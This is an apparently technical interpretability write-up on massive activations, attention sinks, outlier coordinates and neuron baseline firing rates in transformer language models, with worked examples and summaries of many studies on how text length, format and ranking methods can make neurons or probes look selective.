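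Larger spikes don't make stronger sinks either. Without weight decay, which pulls the weights towards zero during training, the peak value more than tripled while the sink ratio fell. The extra size doesn't help because RMSNorm removes almost all of it. In the example above, tripling the two large coordinates would change their normalised values by less than 0.1%.

The quadratic amplifier isn't essential either. With ungated MLP layers, the peak was 3,369. Replacing each MLP layer with a single linear layer lowered the peak to 688, and replacing each with more attention lowered it to 637. In the last two models, the large values built up over several layers. All three models had a higher sink ratio than the baseline.

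The experiments with gates are the best evidence about what sinks do. A gate multiplies a head's output by a learned factor, so a head can contribute nothing without needing a sink. When the gate depended on the current hidden state, the sinks and the spikes both almost disappeared, with no loss in perplexity. A gate that was the same for every input left most of the sinks in place. This suggests that sinks substitute for a gate that responds to context.

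Sun and colleagues also conclude that sinks mainly help with predictions from nearby words, because few sinks remained in a model trained with a loss that covered only positions after the first 1,024. But they measured sinks on 64-token texts, where every position is one that the loss excluded. The model might still use sinks on longer texts like those it was trained on.

Massive activations may also limit how much tokens affect each other. *Towards Understanding Massive Activations in Attention Sink Mechanism* argues that sinks reduce mixing between ordinary tokens, while massive activations reduce mixing between ordinary tokens and the sink. In one experiment on a model with suppressed massive activations, removing the sink token's value vector brought the sinks back. This fits the idea that massive activations keep the sink token's content from reaching other tokens, since a token with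 no value vector has no content to pass on.

### Compression valleys

The hidden states of a text often appear to occupy far fewer directions in a model's middle layers than at either end. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues trace this "compression valley" to massive activations, and much of their argument is simple algebra. Put the hidden states of one text into a matrix X, with one row per token. The square of its largest singular value, σ₁², is the largest possible value of ‖Xv‖² for a vector v of length 1. If v points along the spike token, ‖Xv‖² is at least that token's squared length M. Let R be the sum of the other tokens' squared lengths. Then

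σ₁² / Σσ_i² ≥ M / (M + R)

Suppose 999 token vectors have length 50 and one has length 5,000. The long vector's squared length, M, is 25 million, and the squared lengths of the others add up to R, about 2.5 million. One direction therefore holds at least 90.9% of the total squared length. The full theorem adds a term for how well the other vectors line up with the long one, but this term was small in practice. In Pythia-410M, the bound was almost exact in the middle layers.

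This would also explain the bell-shaped anisotropy profile that Razzhigaev and colleagues found in decoders, because their score is nearly the same quantity and massive activations are mostly confined to the middle layers. To test the cause, Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues stopped the first MLP layer of Llama 3 8B from writing to the first token. The valley disappeared, and the share of heads with a sink at that token fell from at least 85% to zero. In some other models, sinks persisted after the valley had gone. In Gemma 7B, all tokens start out with long vectors, and the model produces the same imbalance by shortening every vector except the first token's.

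Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues also propose a larger theory, in which a model mixes information between tokens in its early layers, compresses it in the middle and refines it at the end. They point out that simple classifiers trained on hidden states work best at 25% to 75% of a model's depth, where the valley is. The algebra doesn't support this theory, because it doesn't constrain the other tokens. In the example, the 999 ordinary hidden states could be spread evenly over every available direction. Measuring again without the spike token would show whether the model compresses the other hidden states.

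### Outlier coordinates as a default prediction

Massive activations are mostly gone by the last layer, but other large values appear there. These affect most tokens, and most of the coordinates involved are not outliers in earlier layers. Macocco and colleagues found that zeroing these values together reduced accuracy in six of eight models. They also looked at how the predictions changed.

Macocco and colleagues had each model predict the next token after 50,000 Wikipedia passages of 100 words each. Pythia-12B has 36 outliers among its 5,120 last-layer coordinates. Zeroing them lowered its accuracy from 43.0% to 34.3% and raised the number of different tokens it predicted from 7,504 to 11,116. When they kept the 36 outliers and zeroed everything else, the model predicted only 195 different tokens, and it predicted "the" for 15,272 of the passages. Its predictions were still correct 4.7%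 of the time, compared with less than 0.1% when they kept 36 random coordinates.

The outliers seem to work as a constant. We can split a token's score, h·w_k, into two sums:

h·w_k = Σ_outliers h_i w_ki + Σ_others h_i w_ki

If the outliers have nearly the same values on every input, the first sum is a fixed number for each token, so it can act as the separate constant that the output formula lacks. In Pythia-12B, this sum was about 5 for "the", which multiplies the odds of "the" by about 150 relative to a token whose sum is zero.

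The sum stayed about as large when the model predicted "States" instead of "the". The outliers still favoured "the", but the other coordinates gave "States" a higher total. The same pattern held for other words, and in Mistral 7B, Llama 3 8B, OLMo 2 13B and Qwen2.5-14B. When the default is wrong, the rest of the hidden state has to outweigh it, because these models don't switch it off.

Three models don't fit:

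| Model | Outliers | Accuracy, before and after zeroing them | Different tokens predicted, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-13B | 4 | 42.7%, 42.5% | 7,911, 9,026 |
| Gemma-9B | 6 | 48.4%, 48.0% | 8,229, 8,539 |
| StableLM-12B | 23 | 49.4%, 30.2% | 8,029, 1,821 |

In OPT-13B and Gemma-9B, the outliers' contributions to a token's score add up to almost nothing, so these large coordinates have little effect on the prediction. The outliers in StableLM-12B have a strong effect, but removing them makes its predictions less varied, when under this explanation they should become more varied. Macocco and colleagues also note that in earlier work, BERT predicted frequent words more often after its outliers were removed. A coordinate's size therefore doesn't show whether it has this function, or any function.

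Pythia-12B defaulted to common words before most of its outliers appeared. After 500 training steps, it had one outlier, predicted only 667 different tokens, and overpredicted words like "the", "and" and "of". By step 4,000 it had 38 outliers, but zeroing them reduced accuracy by only 0.4 percentage points. By the end of training, zeroing the outliers reduced accuracy by 8.7 points. The outliers seem to have gradually taken over a function that the model already performed in another way.

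The outliers come at least partly from fixed weights. The last MLP layer's output weights are unusually large along directions that favour the outlier coordinates, and in Pythia-12B the scale and constant of the final LayerNorm are also unusually large there. But the outliers are not perfectly constant, and the values of some correlate with how common the predicted word is. Zeroing a coordinate removes both its average and its variation. Replacing it with its average would remove only the variation, which would show how much of the effect of zeroing comes from the constant part.

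### Entropy and token-frequency neurons

Some individual neurons do similar work. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes token-frequency neurons, which raise or lower each token's score in proportion to the logarithm of its frequency. If one word is 50,000 times as common as another, its log frequency is about 10.8 higher. A neuron that adds 0.1 times the log frequency to every score would almost triple the odds of the common word relative to the rare one. A negative activation would shift the odds towards rare words.

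Stolfo and colleagues also studied entropy neurons, which affect how confident a prediction is. Entropy measures how widely the probability is spread over possible next tokens. These neurons' output weights are unusually large but point in directions that have almost no direct effect on any token's score. The neurons work through the final normalisation instead. Suppose the hidden state has length 3, and an entropy neuron adds a perpendicular vector of length 4. The new length is 5, so normalisation shrinks the original part to 3/5 of what it would have been. Every score shrinks by the same factor, which makes the model less certain without changing the ranking of the tokens. If the top token's score was 5 higher than the next token's, the odds between them fall from about 148 to 1 to about 20 to 1.

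Stolfo and colleagues found entropy neurons in models with up to 7 billion parameters. Such a neuron could be more active on poetry than on legal boilerplate just because the next word in poetry is harder to predict, without detecting poetry itself. Macocco and colleagues suggest that token-frequency neurons and outlier coordinates may be parts of one mechanism, but they didn't test this.

### Whether the work requires large values

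Models clearly use massive activations, yet similar models can learn without them. These findings are compatible because removing the activations from a trained model is different from training a model without them. In Llama 3 8B, the queries had adapted during training to the spike token's nearly constant key, so removing the spike also removed the sinks. Sun and colleagues' DynamicTanh model never had large spikes and learned to form sinks another way.

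In a fine-tuned Qwen3-4B, Shi and colleagues zeroed the first token's entire input to attention in the layers after the spike. The average score on five question-answering benchmarks fell from 64.4% to 37.9%. When they applied the same change during fine-tuning, the score was 62.2%. Most of the drop therefore occurred because the other weights had not adapted to the change, as was also true when Kovaleva and colleagues disabled outliers in BERT.

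Shi and colleagues argue that it is better to weaken sinks than to remove them. Zeroing a tenth of the coordinates, chosen by the size of their RMSNorm scales, gave slightly better scores than ordinary fine-tuning. Fine-tuning with added gates lowered the score on the general-knowledge benchmark MMLU from 53.6% to 49.5%. But adding gates to a trained model is a much larger change than zeroing some of its coordinates. When Sun and colleagues included gates from the start of training, their models' perplexity was no worse.

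These results show that a 7-billion-parameter model can reach the same perplexity without massive activations, but massive activations may still do useful work in the models that have them. Perplexity is also an average over ordinary text, so two models with equal perplexity could still differ in a particular ability.

Massive activations can occur even when a model has another way to absorb attention. In OpenAI's GPT OSS models, each head has a learned entry that can absorb attention without assigning it to any token, much like Kaul and colleagues' softmax-1. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues found that GPT OSS still has massive activations and sinks on the first token. They suggest this is because the learned entry has no value vector and so can't add a constant to a head's output. DeepSeek-V4 has a similar entry, and *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers* (2026) reports that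 the model's first token can still receive substantial attention.

The default towards common words needs only a component that all the final hidden states share. This component works just as well when it is spread evenly over all the coordinates, so the default doesn't depend on large coordinates.

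## Why a neuron can have a high baseline on any text

All hidden states share a component that adds the same amount to a given neuron's input on every token, whatever the text is about. If that amount is large and positive, the neuron is active on nearly any text, and if it is large and negative, the neuron is nearly always inactive. A neuron's baseline activation is its typical value over a broad sample of text, and this constant contribution explains much of it.

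### A constant plus a part that depends on the text

Write the normalised vector that an MLP layer reads as x = m + δ, where m is now the average of x over many texts and δ is one token's deviation from it. Before applying σ, a plain neuron computes its pre-activation:

w·x + b = (w·m + b) + w·δ

The first part, the offset, is the same for every token. The second part averages zero and depends on the text. Its standard deviation, the spread, is √(wᵀΣw), where Σ is the covariance matrix of δ. If w·δ is normally distributed, the share of tokens with a positive pre-activation is

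firing rate = Φ(offset/spread)

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. The table also gives the average activation for a neuron with a spread of 1 and the activation function ReLU, which turns negative values into zero.

| Offset divided by spread | Firing rate | Average activation |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 99.9% | 3.0 |
| 1.5 | 93% | 1.5 |
| 0 | 50% | 0.4 |
| −2 | 2% | 0.008 |

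Two neurons with the same weights w but different biases b react to the same differences between texts, yet one could fire on 93% of tokens and the other on 2%.

Cao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse and Blessing of Mean Bias in FP4-Quantized LLM Training*, trained Qwen3-0.6B, a model with 600 million parameters, on 100 billion tokens and measured m and δ at the input to its MLP layers. In the last layer, nearly every token's vector had a positive cosine with the mean vector. The mean vector also grew during training relative to the typical length of a token's vector. Late in training, the mean typically accounted for about 95% of the squared size of the largest 0.1% of values in a deep layer, up from almost none early on. After they subtracted the mean, the values were much closer to a normal distribution.

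These are values of single coordinates of x. A neuron adds up hundreds of them, which usually brings the distribution closer to normal. The exception is a neuron that detects something rare. Its w·δ is slightly negative on most tokens and very large on a few, so with an offset of zero it can fire on 1% of tokens, while the formula gives 50%.

An offset affects how often a neuron exceeds a high threshold even more than it affects the firing rate. Cao and colleagues prove that an offset increases the frequency of extreme values exponentially. With an offset of 3 and a spread of 1, a neuron's pre-activation exceeds 5 on 2.3% of tokens. Without the offset, it would exceed 5 on about one token in 3.5 million.

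### How little alignment with the mean vector it takes

RMSNorm gives every vector a squared length of d, so the average cosine A between tokens is exactly ‖m‖²/d. Suppose that b is zero and δ varies equally in all directions. Then

offset/spread = cos θ · √(dA/(1 − A))

where θ is the angle between w and m. With 768 coordinates and an average cosine of 0.76, as in the running example, the square root is about 49. A cosine of 0.03 between w and m is then enough for a firing rate of 93%. The two vectors are 88 degrees apart, which most people would call perpendicular.

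Random weights often line up that well by chance. The cosine between a random w and m has a standard deviation of 1/√d, so the ratio of offset to spread has a standard deviation of √(A/(1 − A)), whatever the number of coordinates. The share of neurons with random weights that fire on more than 93% of tokens is therefore:

| Average cosine | Share of neurons firing on over 93% of tokens |
|---|---|
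| 0.1 | almost none |
| 0.5 | 7% |
| 0.76 | 20% |
| 0.99 | 44% |

As many neurons fire on fewer than 7% of tokens as on more than 93%. At an average cosine of 0.5, every firing rate from 0% to 100% is equally common. These figures assume an even spread, which real models don't have, but they show that a neuron can have a high baseline without having a special function. We should expect some neurons in a strongly anisotropic model to have one.

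A neuron with a high baseline can also raise the baselines of later neurons. It adds nearly the same vector to the residual stream at every token, which can lengthen the mean vector in the later neurons' input. Cao and colleagues found that late in training, the growth of the mean component within a layer came mainly from the MLP, but they did not trace this growth to particular neurons.

### Biases, large weights and outlier coordinates

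The constant b, or bias, is the most direct source of an offset. In models with LayerNorm, a second source is the learned constant that LayerNorm adds to each coordinate. Gibson (2025) notes in *Decomposing Attention To Find Context-Sensitive Neurons* that LayerNorm's learned scale and constant can be folded into the weights that read from it. If β is the vector of these constants, the neuron's effective bias is b + w·β.

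Llama-style models have neither source of offset, because their MLP layers have no b and RMSNorm adds no constant. The offset is therefore exactly w·m, and only the mean vector can act as a bias. If a neuron in such a model has an offset of −2 times its spread, it fires on 2% of tokens, and subtracting the mean vector from its input would raise that to 50%. This possible use of a shared component, like the default towards common words, doesn't depend on large coordinates.

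Large input weights, by contrast, scale both the offset and the spread. Without a bias, multiplying w by 10 multiplies every pre-activation by 10 but leaves the firing rate unchanged. Suppose one neuron has an offset of 1.5 and a spread of 1, and another has an offset of 15 and a spread of 10. Both are positive on 93% of tokens. But if we count a neuron as active only when its pre-activation exceeds 5, the first is active on 0.02% of tokens and the second on 84%.

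The size of an activation is also partly arbitrary. In a gated neuron, multiplying w_up by 10 and dividing the output weights by 10 makes the activations ten times larger, but the neuron still writes the same vectors to the residual stream. Comparing the raw activations of two neurons is therefore meaningless without accounting for their output weights.

An outlier coordinate lets a small weight produce a large offset. In the running example, RMSNorm reduces the coordinate that averages 50 to about 24, and the standard deviation of the other 767 to about 0.48. With a weight of only 0.03 on the large coordinate, a neuron whose w has length 1 gets an offset of 0.73 and a firing rate of 93%. That weight makes up less than a thousandth of the squared length of w, so it would be easy to overlook among the neuron's larger weights. In a real model, the normalisation's learned scale for that coordinate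 can strengthen or weaken the effect.

If the outlier coordinate has a large variance instead of a large mean, it widens the spread of the neuron's activations. Those activations then vary with whatever changes that coordinate, which in the models Timkey and van Schijndel studied was often something as ordinary as a full stop.

### Gated neurons have two offsets

A gated neuron has two readings, w_gate·x and w_up·x, each with its own offset and spread. The table shows what happens when both stay close to their offsets.

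| Gate offset | Up offset | Typical activation |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3 | 11.8 |
| 4 | −3 | −11.8 |
| 4 | 0 | small, of either sign |
| −4 | 3 | −0.2 |

A neuron with a high baseline, positive or negative, usually has a clearly positive gate offset and an up offset far from zero. In a model without biases, both offsets come from the mean vector, so their product grows with the square of the mean vector's length.

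The third row is misleading if the up reading has a sizeable spread. With a spread of 3, the activation is often around 10 or −10, but the average is close to zero, so someone who looked only at the average would conclude that the neuron is usually off. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a neuron in Llama 3.1 8B whose strongest positive activations are on the English pronoun "it" and whose strongest negative ones are on various Russian nouns and pronouns. Strong positive and negative activations like these can cancel when averaged.

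A gated neuron can also have a baseline with no offsets at all. The average product of its two readings is

(gate offset)(up offset) + w_gateᵀΣw_up

The last term is the covariance of the readings. If both offsets are zero, both spreads are 3, and the readings have a correlation of 0.8, the average product is 7.2. With a ReLU gate, the activation is zero in the half of cases where the gate reading is negative, so the average activation is 3.6.

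Gerstner and Schütze found that w_gate and w_up are nearly perpendicular in many neurons but seem to represent the same concept, which they call double checking. If δ varied equally in all directions, the readings of perpendicular weights would be uncorrelated and the last term would be zero. But hidden states vary more in some directions than in others, so the readings can be correlated. Anisotropy can therefore raise a gated neuron's baseline through these unequal variances as well as through the mean.

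### Why a longer residual vector does not raise the activation

The residual stream vector h gets longer with depth, but in a pre-norm model this alone does not make neurons' activations larger in later layers. RMSNorm divides h by its length, so doubling h leaves the normalized input x, and every neuron's activation, unchanged.

A neuron's reading depends on the direction of the vector h. Suppose that h has a component of 3 along the neuron's w, which has length 1, and a perpendicular part of length 4. With 768 coordinates, RMSNorm rescales the total length from 5 to 27.7, and the reading is 16.6. If the whole vector doubles, the reading is still 16.6. If only the perpendicular part doubles, the reading falls to 9.7, even though h is longer.

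A raw projection of the residual stream, which is the dot product of a chosen direction with h before normalisation, doubles when h doubles. A direction may therefore seem to become more active with depth only because the stream grows. Comparisons between tokens in one layer need the same caution if their vectors differ in length.

OLMo 2 is an exception. It normalises after each layer rather than before, so its MLP layers receive the residual stream at its actual length, and a longer vector does raise their neurons' activations.

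### What firing rates look like in practice

Firing rates are easiest to measure in models that use ReLU or a variant of it, because an inactive neuron then outputs exactly zero. *BitSparse* (2026) measured two models with ReLU², which squares the positive values. In *Sparser, Faster, Lighter Transformer Language Models* (2026), Cetin, Peluchetti and colleagues trained gated models with 1.5 billion parameters and 5,632 neurons per layer, and added a penalty on the size of the activations in one version.

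| Model | Activation function | Neurons active on an average token |
|---|---|---|
| 162 million parameters, start of training | ReLU² | 50% |
| The same, later in training | ReLU² | 18% |
| Nemotron-H-8B | ReLU² | 7% |
| 1.5 billion parameters | ReLU gate | 16% |
| The same, with the penalty | ReLU gate | 0.5% |
| 1.5 billion parameters | SiLU gate | 100% |

The 50% at the start is what random weights should give. However strong the mean vector is, random weights are as likely to point away from it as towards it. Training then turns most neurons off most of the time. Cetin and colleagues' models have no biases in their MLP layers, so the drop from 50% to 16% probably means that most gate weights point slightly away from the mean vector. Rare, strong responses could also lower the rate without any offset. (Cetin and colleagues describe the unpenalised model as having "more than 20% sparsity".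 With 911 of 5,632 neurons active, 84% of the values are zero.)

The 100% in the last row follows from the definition, because SiLU almost never returns exactly zero. For gated Llama neurons, *Soft Reasoning* (2025) instead counts a neuron as active when its gate value is above zero, so firing rates from different papers are often not comparable.

An average firing rate of 7% can come from very different sets of neurons. Every neuron could fire on 7% of tokens, or 7% of neurons could fire on every token and the rest never. *BitSparse* found that the share of zeros in Nemotron-H hardly varied between batches of text, with an average of 92.7% and a minimum of 91.8%, but either case would produce that stability.

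The average firing rate limits how many neurons can always be active. In Nemotron-H, at most 8% of neurons can have firing rates above 93%. In the penalised model, where 29 neurons per layer are active on an average token, at most about 31 per layer can fire that often. That model averaged 46.2% accuracy on seven benchmarks, compared with 46.4% without the penalty, so a model can do well with very few always-active neurons.

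Baselines also depend on position in the text. Cetin and colleagues found that many more neurons are active on the first few tokens of a text than later on. In *Neurons in Large Language Models*, Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis (2023) found neurons in OPT models that fire only at certain positions, regardless of the text. In the second layer of the smallest model, ten such neurons together covered every position.

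Dead neurons are the opposite extreme. Voita and colleagues ran more than 20 million tokens of varied text and code through OPT models, which use ReLU. In some layers of the 66-billion-parameter model, over 70% of neurons never fired. Larger models had more dead neurons, and the layers with many of them were all in the first half of the network. Under the normal approximation, if a neuron fires less than once in 20 million tokens, its offset is below zero by at least 5.3 times its spread. Some of these neurons may instead detect patterns too rare to occur in the sample.

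A short sample isn't enough to show that a neuron is dead. In a test of factual knowledge, *Sharing Matters* (2024) found that fewer than 10% of the neurons that were inactive on one example stayed inactive on all the examples.

Many of the rarely firing neurons in OPT are very selective. Voita and colleagues counted 5,351 neurons in the largest model that fire almost exclusively on one to five tokens, such as "weather" and its variants, and on nearly every occurrence of them. A neuron with a normally distributed pre-activation could fire just as rarely, but on a scattering of different tokens, so a low firing rate alone doesn't show that a neuron is selective.

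The layers with low firing rates also differ between model families. *Understanding the role of FFNs in driving multilingual behaviour in LLMs* (2024) found that average firing rates in XGLM, a family of multilingual models, drop near the output layers, whereas in OPT the rarely firing neurons are in the first half of the network.

### Neurons that turn up for every prompt

Arora and colleagues encountered high baselines when they traced which neurons in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct produce a given answer. Twelve neurons, each in a different layer, appeared in the results for every dataset and at many token positions. They describe these neurons as always activated and removed them by hand because the neurons didn't seem to provide information about any particular task. Twelve is a tiny fraction of the model's about 459,000 neurons, but the researchers were looking only for neurons with a large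 effect on the output, so they could have missed others with high baselines.

The method itself favours such neurons. To score a neuron on a single prompt, Arora and colleagues multiplied its activation by the output's sensitivity to it:

score = a · ∂(output)/∂a

If a neuron has an activation of 12 on every prompt and a sensitivity of 0.1, the product of the two gives it a score of 1.2 every time. For pairs of prompts that differed in one respect, the score multiplied sensitivity by the difference between the two activations instead, so the same neuron would score zero.

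Chen, Dejl and Toni (2025), in *Identifying Query-Relevant Neurons in Large Language Models for Long-Form Texts*, found a similar group, which they call common neurons, in Llama 2 7B. They asked the model 1,152 multiple-choice questions about school subjects and about facts in six languages, and looked for neurons that contributed to the answers. They counted a neuron as common if they identified it for more than 30% of the questions. Most common neurons were in the top layer, and their output weights favoured words like "and" and "to", punctuation marks, the names of months, or option letters such as "B" and "C".

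The link to frequent words fits the idea of a default prediction, and some of these neurons may be token-frequency neurons. The link to option letters has a simpler explanation, which is that every answer in the experiment was a single letter, so a neuron that promotes "B" would help with many questions regardless of topic. Chen and colleagues also defined common neurons by their contribution to the answer, not by how often they fire, so the results don't show that these neurons are active on other text, such as a novel or a recipe.

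Their comparison with a simpler method is more informative. They doubled or zeroed the neurons chosen for a question, then divided the effect on that kind of question by the effect on unrelated ones:

| How they chose the neurons | Ratio for school subjects, doubling and zeroing | Ratio for languages, doubling and zeroing |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 1.0, 0.6 | 2.0, 1.0 |
| Highest activations | 1.0, 1.0 | 1.1, 1.1 |
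| Their method, with common neurons | 2.8, 1.8 | 10.4, 8.5 |
| Their method, without common neurons | 4.4, 5.6 | 41.2, 36.0 |

The most active neurons affected unrelated questions about as much as related ones, so choosing them was no better than choosing at random. Removing the common neurons made the full method much more specific.

### What zero means for a neuron with a baseline

Researchers often test what a neuron does by setting its activation to zero. For a neuron that is usually at zero, this removes only its response. If a neuron has a baseline of 12 and output weights v, zeroing it also removes about 12v from the residual stream at every token. Later neurons were trained with a mean vector that includes 12v, so their offsets change on every text. Mean-patching, which replaces the activation with its average on reference text, avoids most of this change.

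The same problem arises when engineers zero a model's small activations to save computing time. *Resting Neurons, Active Insights* (2025) proposes restoring what the model loses by adding learned activation vectors that are the same for every input. The paper compares these vectors to the spontaneous firing of neurons in the brain.

Pochinkov, Pasero and Shibayama (2024), in *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads*, studied which replacement value does the least damage. Their "attention neurons" are not MLP neurons but the entries of a head's weighted average of value vectors. An offset passes through this average intact, since the attention weights add up to one:

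Σ_j A_ij W_V(m + δ_j) = W_V m + Σ_j A_ij W_V δ_j

Here A_ij is the weight that token i gives token j, and W_V is the matrix that produces the value vectors. In RoBERTa, most of these entries had values centred on zero. A minority did not, and some had two peaks, neither of them at zero. For an entry with two peaks, the average can be a value that it hardly ever takes, so Pochinkov and colleagues also tried the most common value. They replaced a random half of the entries in each model and measured how often its top prediction was right:

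| Replacement value | OPT-1.3B | Mistral 7B | RoBERTa Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| None replaced | 55.1% | 60.1% | 73.0% |
| Most common value | 44.5% | 51.3% | 52.6% |
| Average | 42.4% | 49.7% | 51.1% |
| Zero | 41.8% | 48.0% | 48.7% |
| Value from random tokens | 27.5% | 26.1% | 24.8% |

Zero was the worst of the three constants in all three models, but only by a few points, and in OPT and RoBERTa the gaps were comparable to the variation between random selections. When Pochinkov and colleagues replaced 90% of the entries in RoBERTa, zero did better than the other two constants. We would expect small differences because most entries are centred on zero. Replacing only entries whose usual value is far from zero would be a much sharper test, as would repeating the experiment on MLP neurons, which they left out because the neurons' activation function favours positive values.

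## How a change of text can make an unselective neuron look selective

A common way to look for a neuron that detects medical text is to run medical and general texts through a model and pick the neurons whose average activations differ most. Some of these neurons will have nothing to do with medicine. They may be picked because their activations are large, because the medical texts are shorter or contain more commas, or because a few of several hundred thousand neurons differ by chance.

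### Large activations differ by large amounts

Suppose neuron A averages 10 on general text and 11 on medical text, with a standard deviation of 4 across tokens of general text. Neuron B averages 0.05 on general text and 0.35 on medical text, with a standard deviation of 0.1 on general text. A has the larger raw difference, 1.0 against 0.3, but B has the larger difference in standard deviations, 3 against 0.25. If the activations are normally distributed with the same standard deviation on both kinds of text, A's two distributions overlap by 90% and B's by 13%, so A's activation on a token gives almost no information about whether the text is medical.

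More data doesn't help, because it makes A's difference more statistically significant without making it larger. With 10,000 independent tokens of each kind, the difference is about 18 standard errors, which is highly significant, but it is still small enough that it could easily come from something other than the topic.

*Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2026) shows the effect of scale in Llama 3.1 8B. The paper looks for neurons that respond differently to one of seven languages, using the gate half of each activation, SiLU(w_gate·x). Its main method measures how much a neuron's distributions for different languages overlap, which doesn't depend on scale. An alternative, the Wasserstein distance, measures how far the values in one distribution would have to move to match another, so it is in the same units as the activations. Ranking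 neurons by this distance put those with the largest variance first.

To compare the two methods, the researchers took 2,972 neurons chosen by each and mean-patched them, replacing their values with averages from the other languages. This raised the loss on the target language by 1.20 for the neurons chosen by overlap and by 0.62 for those chosen by Wasserstein distance. Patching damaged the target language 198 times as much as other languages for the overlap neurons, and 117 times as much for the Wasserstein neurons. Mean-patching moves a neuron by the difference between its averages, so if anything the test should have favoured neurons with large raw differences.

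The way neurons are ranked can change which language seems to have its own neurons. In *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?*, Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026) zeroed the neurons that ranked highest for Chinese or English and measured the loss on both languages. When they ranked neurons by activation times gradient, which estimates a neuron's effect on the loss, they found significant selectivity for Chinese in all 17 models but for English in only five. When they ranked neurons by the difference in activation size, they found significant selectivity for each language in seven of nine models.

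### Short texts and the first token

Suppose a neuron has an activation of 60 on the first token of any text and 0 on every other token. If the medical texts are 12-token questions and the general texts are 120-token articles, the neuron averages 5 on the medical texts and 0.5 on the general ones. This tenfold difference makes the neuron look selective for medicine, but it comes entirely from the length of the texts.

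The numbers are invented, but such neurons exist. When Voita and colleagues searched OPT models for neurons that detect particular tokens, they left out the marker at the beginning of the text because it accounted for most of the activations of many neurons. Bondielli, Passaro and colleagues (2026) found something similar in a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a separate network that re-expresses a hidden state as a long list of numbers, called latents, most of which are zero. *Parts-of-Speech as Emergent Categories in SAE Latent Space* describes latents that fired on the word "I" at the start of a sentence. They might have looked like pronoun detectors to someone who saw only those sentences, but when "1." was added in front, they fired on "1." instead.

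A difference in preprocessing can have a similar effect. *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (2025) found massive activations in Gemma-7B, Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B only when the input began with the beginning-of-text marker. If a researcher's code adds the marker to only one of two sets of texts, the averages of the affected residual coordinates will differ for that reason alone. The activations of neurons that take input from those coordinates would probably differ too, though the paper didn't measure this.

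Text length can also affect how selective a neuron looks even when the first token's activation isn't extreme. Some of Voita and colleagues' positional neurons fire only after a certain point in the text. A neuron that starts firing at token 201 would never fire on a 120-token text but would fire on 60% of the tokens in a 500-token text.

One could compare each text's highest activation instead of its average. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2026) does this to reduce the influence of length. Using the maximum works for the neuron with a first-token activation of 60, because its maximum is 60 at any length. For other neurons it introduces the opposite bias, since a longer text has more chances to contain a high value. A neuron that fires on a random 1% of tokens fires at least once in 11% of 12-token texts and in 70% of 120-token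 texts.

### Commas, formatting and other differences between texts

Suppose a neuron has an activation of 8 on commas and 0 on everything else. If commas make up 4% of the tokens in general text and 10% in medical text, its average activation rises from 0.32 to 0.8, although it responds to every comma the same way.

We can separate this effect from a change in how the neuron responds. Let p_k be the share of tokens of kind k, and let a_k be the neuron's average activation on them. With G for general text and M for medical text, the difference between the averages is

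Σ_k (p_k^M − p_k^G) a_k^G + Σ_k p_k^M (a_k^M − a_k^G)

The first sum comes from the mix of tokens, and the second from different responses to the same kind of token. For the comma neuron, the whole difference of 0.48 is in the first sum. But the first sum can also reflect real selectivity. If a neuron fires on "tumour" and "biopsy", it has a higher average on medical text because those words are more common there, and that is a good reason to call it a medical neuron. We can't use the formula to determine which differences between texts belong to the topic.

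Most of the published evidence for this problem concerns probes (simple classifiers trained on hidden states) or SAE latents, and little concerns single neurons. In *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, Devbunova (2026) trained a probe on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct to distinguish test questions from ordinary user requests. The test questions came from benchmarks and had a rigid format, such as multiple choice, while the requests were free-form. The requests were also much shorter at first, with a median of 113 characters against 248, so Devbunova matched the lengths. The probe separated the two groups almost perfectly on data like this. But when another model rewrote the user requests in benchmark format, the probe classified 94.5% of them as tests. Rewriting them in an academic tone without changing the format had almost no effect.

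Devbunova then trained a second probe on data in which both tests and user requests came in both formats. This probe classified only 7.2% of the reformatted requests as tests. The result would be stronger evidence that the model represents being tested if the tests and user requests had come from the same sources. All the free-form "test" prompts, for instance, were opening lines from one dialogue dataset, so the probe could have learned to recognise that dataset.

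Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*, studied an even more complete confound. They took deductive, inductive and abductive problems, each type from its own benchmark, and a probe on Qwen3-14B identified the type of reasoning with 100% accuracy. The probe could have been identifying the benchmark instead. After they removed everything in the hidden states that was linearly related to the benchmark and two other format features, accuracy fell to chance. They conclude that format explains all of the probe's success, but the removal also deleted any information about the type of reasoning, so accuracy would have fallen to chance even if the probe had been using that information. With data like this, no analysis of the hidden states can separate the two explanations.

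The words around a text can matter even when the text itself stays the same. *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (2026) placed the same tasks inside several framings that presented the prompt as a test or as real use. The directions that separated test from real use were much less similar between framings than between two halves of the tasks with the same framing. A chat template also surrounds the text, so comparing chat prompts with plain documents carries a similar risk.

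Ma and colleagues directly tested how the mix of tokens affects SAE latents. They selected the 100 latents whose activations differed most between text with step-by-step reasoning and text without it. They then inserted a few of the tokens that activated each latent most into the text without reasoning. Depending on the model, layer and dataset, 45% to 90% of the latents activated. These percentages may be somewhat too high, because they count the strongest effect among several ways of inserting the tokens. Still, a latent that activates when a token such as "wait" is added to text without reasoning isn't a good detector of reasoning.

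Single neurons can also respond to such differences. *How to Generalize the Detection of AI-Generated Text* (Borile and Abrate, 2025) describes "confounding neurons" in detectors of AI-written text. These neurons reflect peculiarities of the training dataset rather than whether an AI wrote the text. The detectors worked better on new topics after an intervention on these neurons.

A change of dataset can also change what a unit seems to detect. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) looked at the ten sentences in each dataset that gave a coordinate in BERT's last layer its highest values. (They call it a neuron, but it is a residual coordinate.) For coordinate 221, the top sentences from a question-and-answer site asked about the meaning of songs, those from one Wikipedia dataset began with dates, and those from novels described someone taking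 an object out of a pocket or a briefcase.

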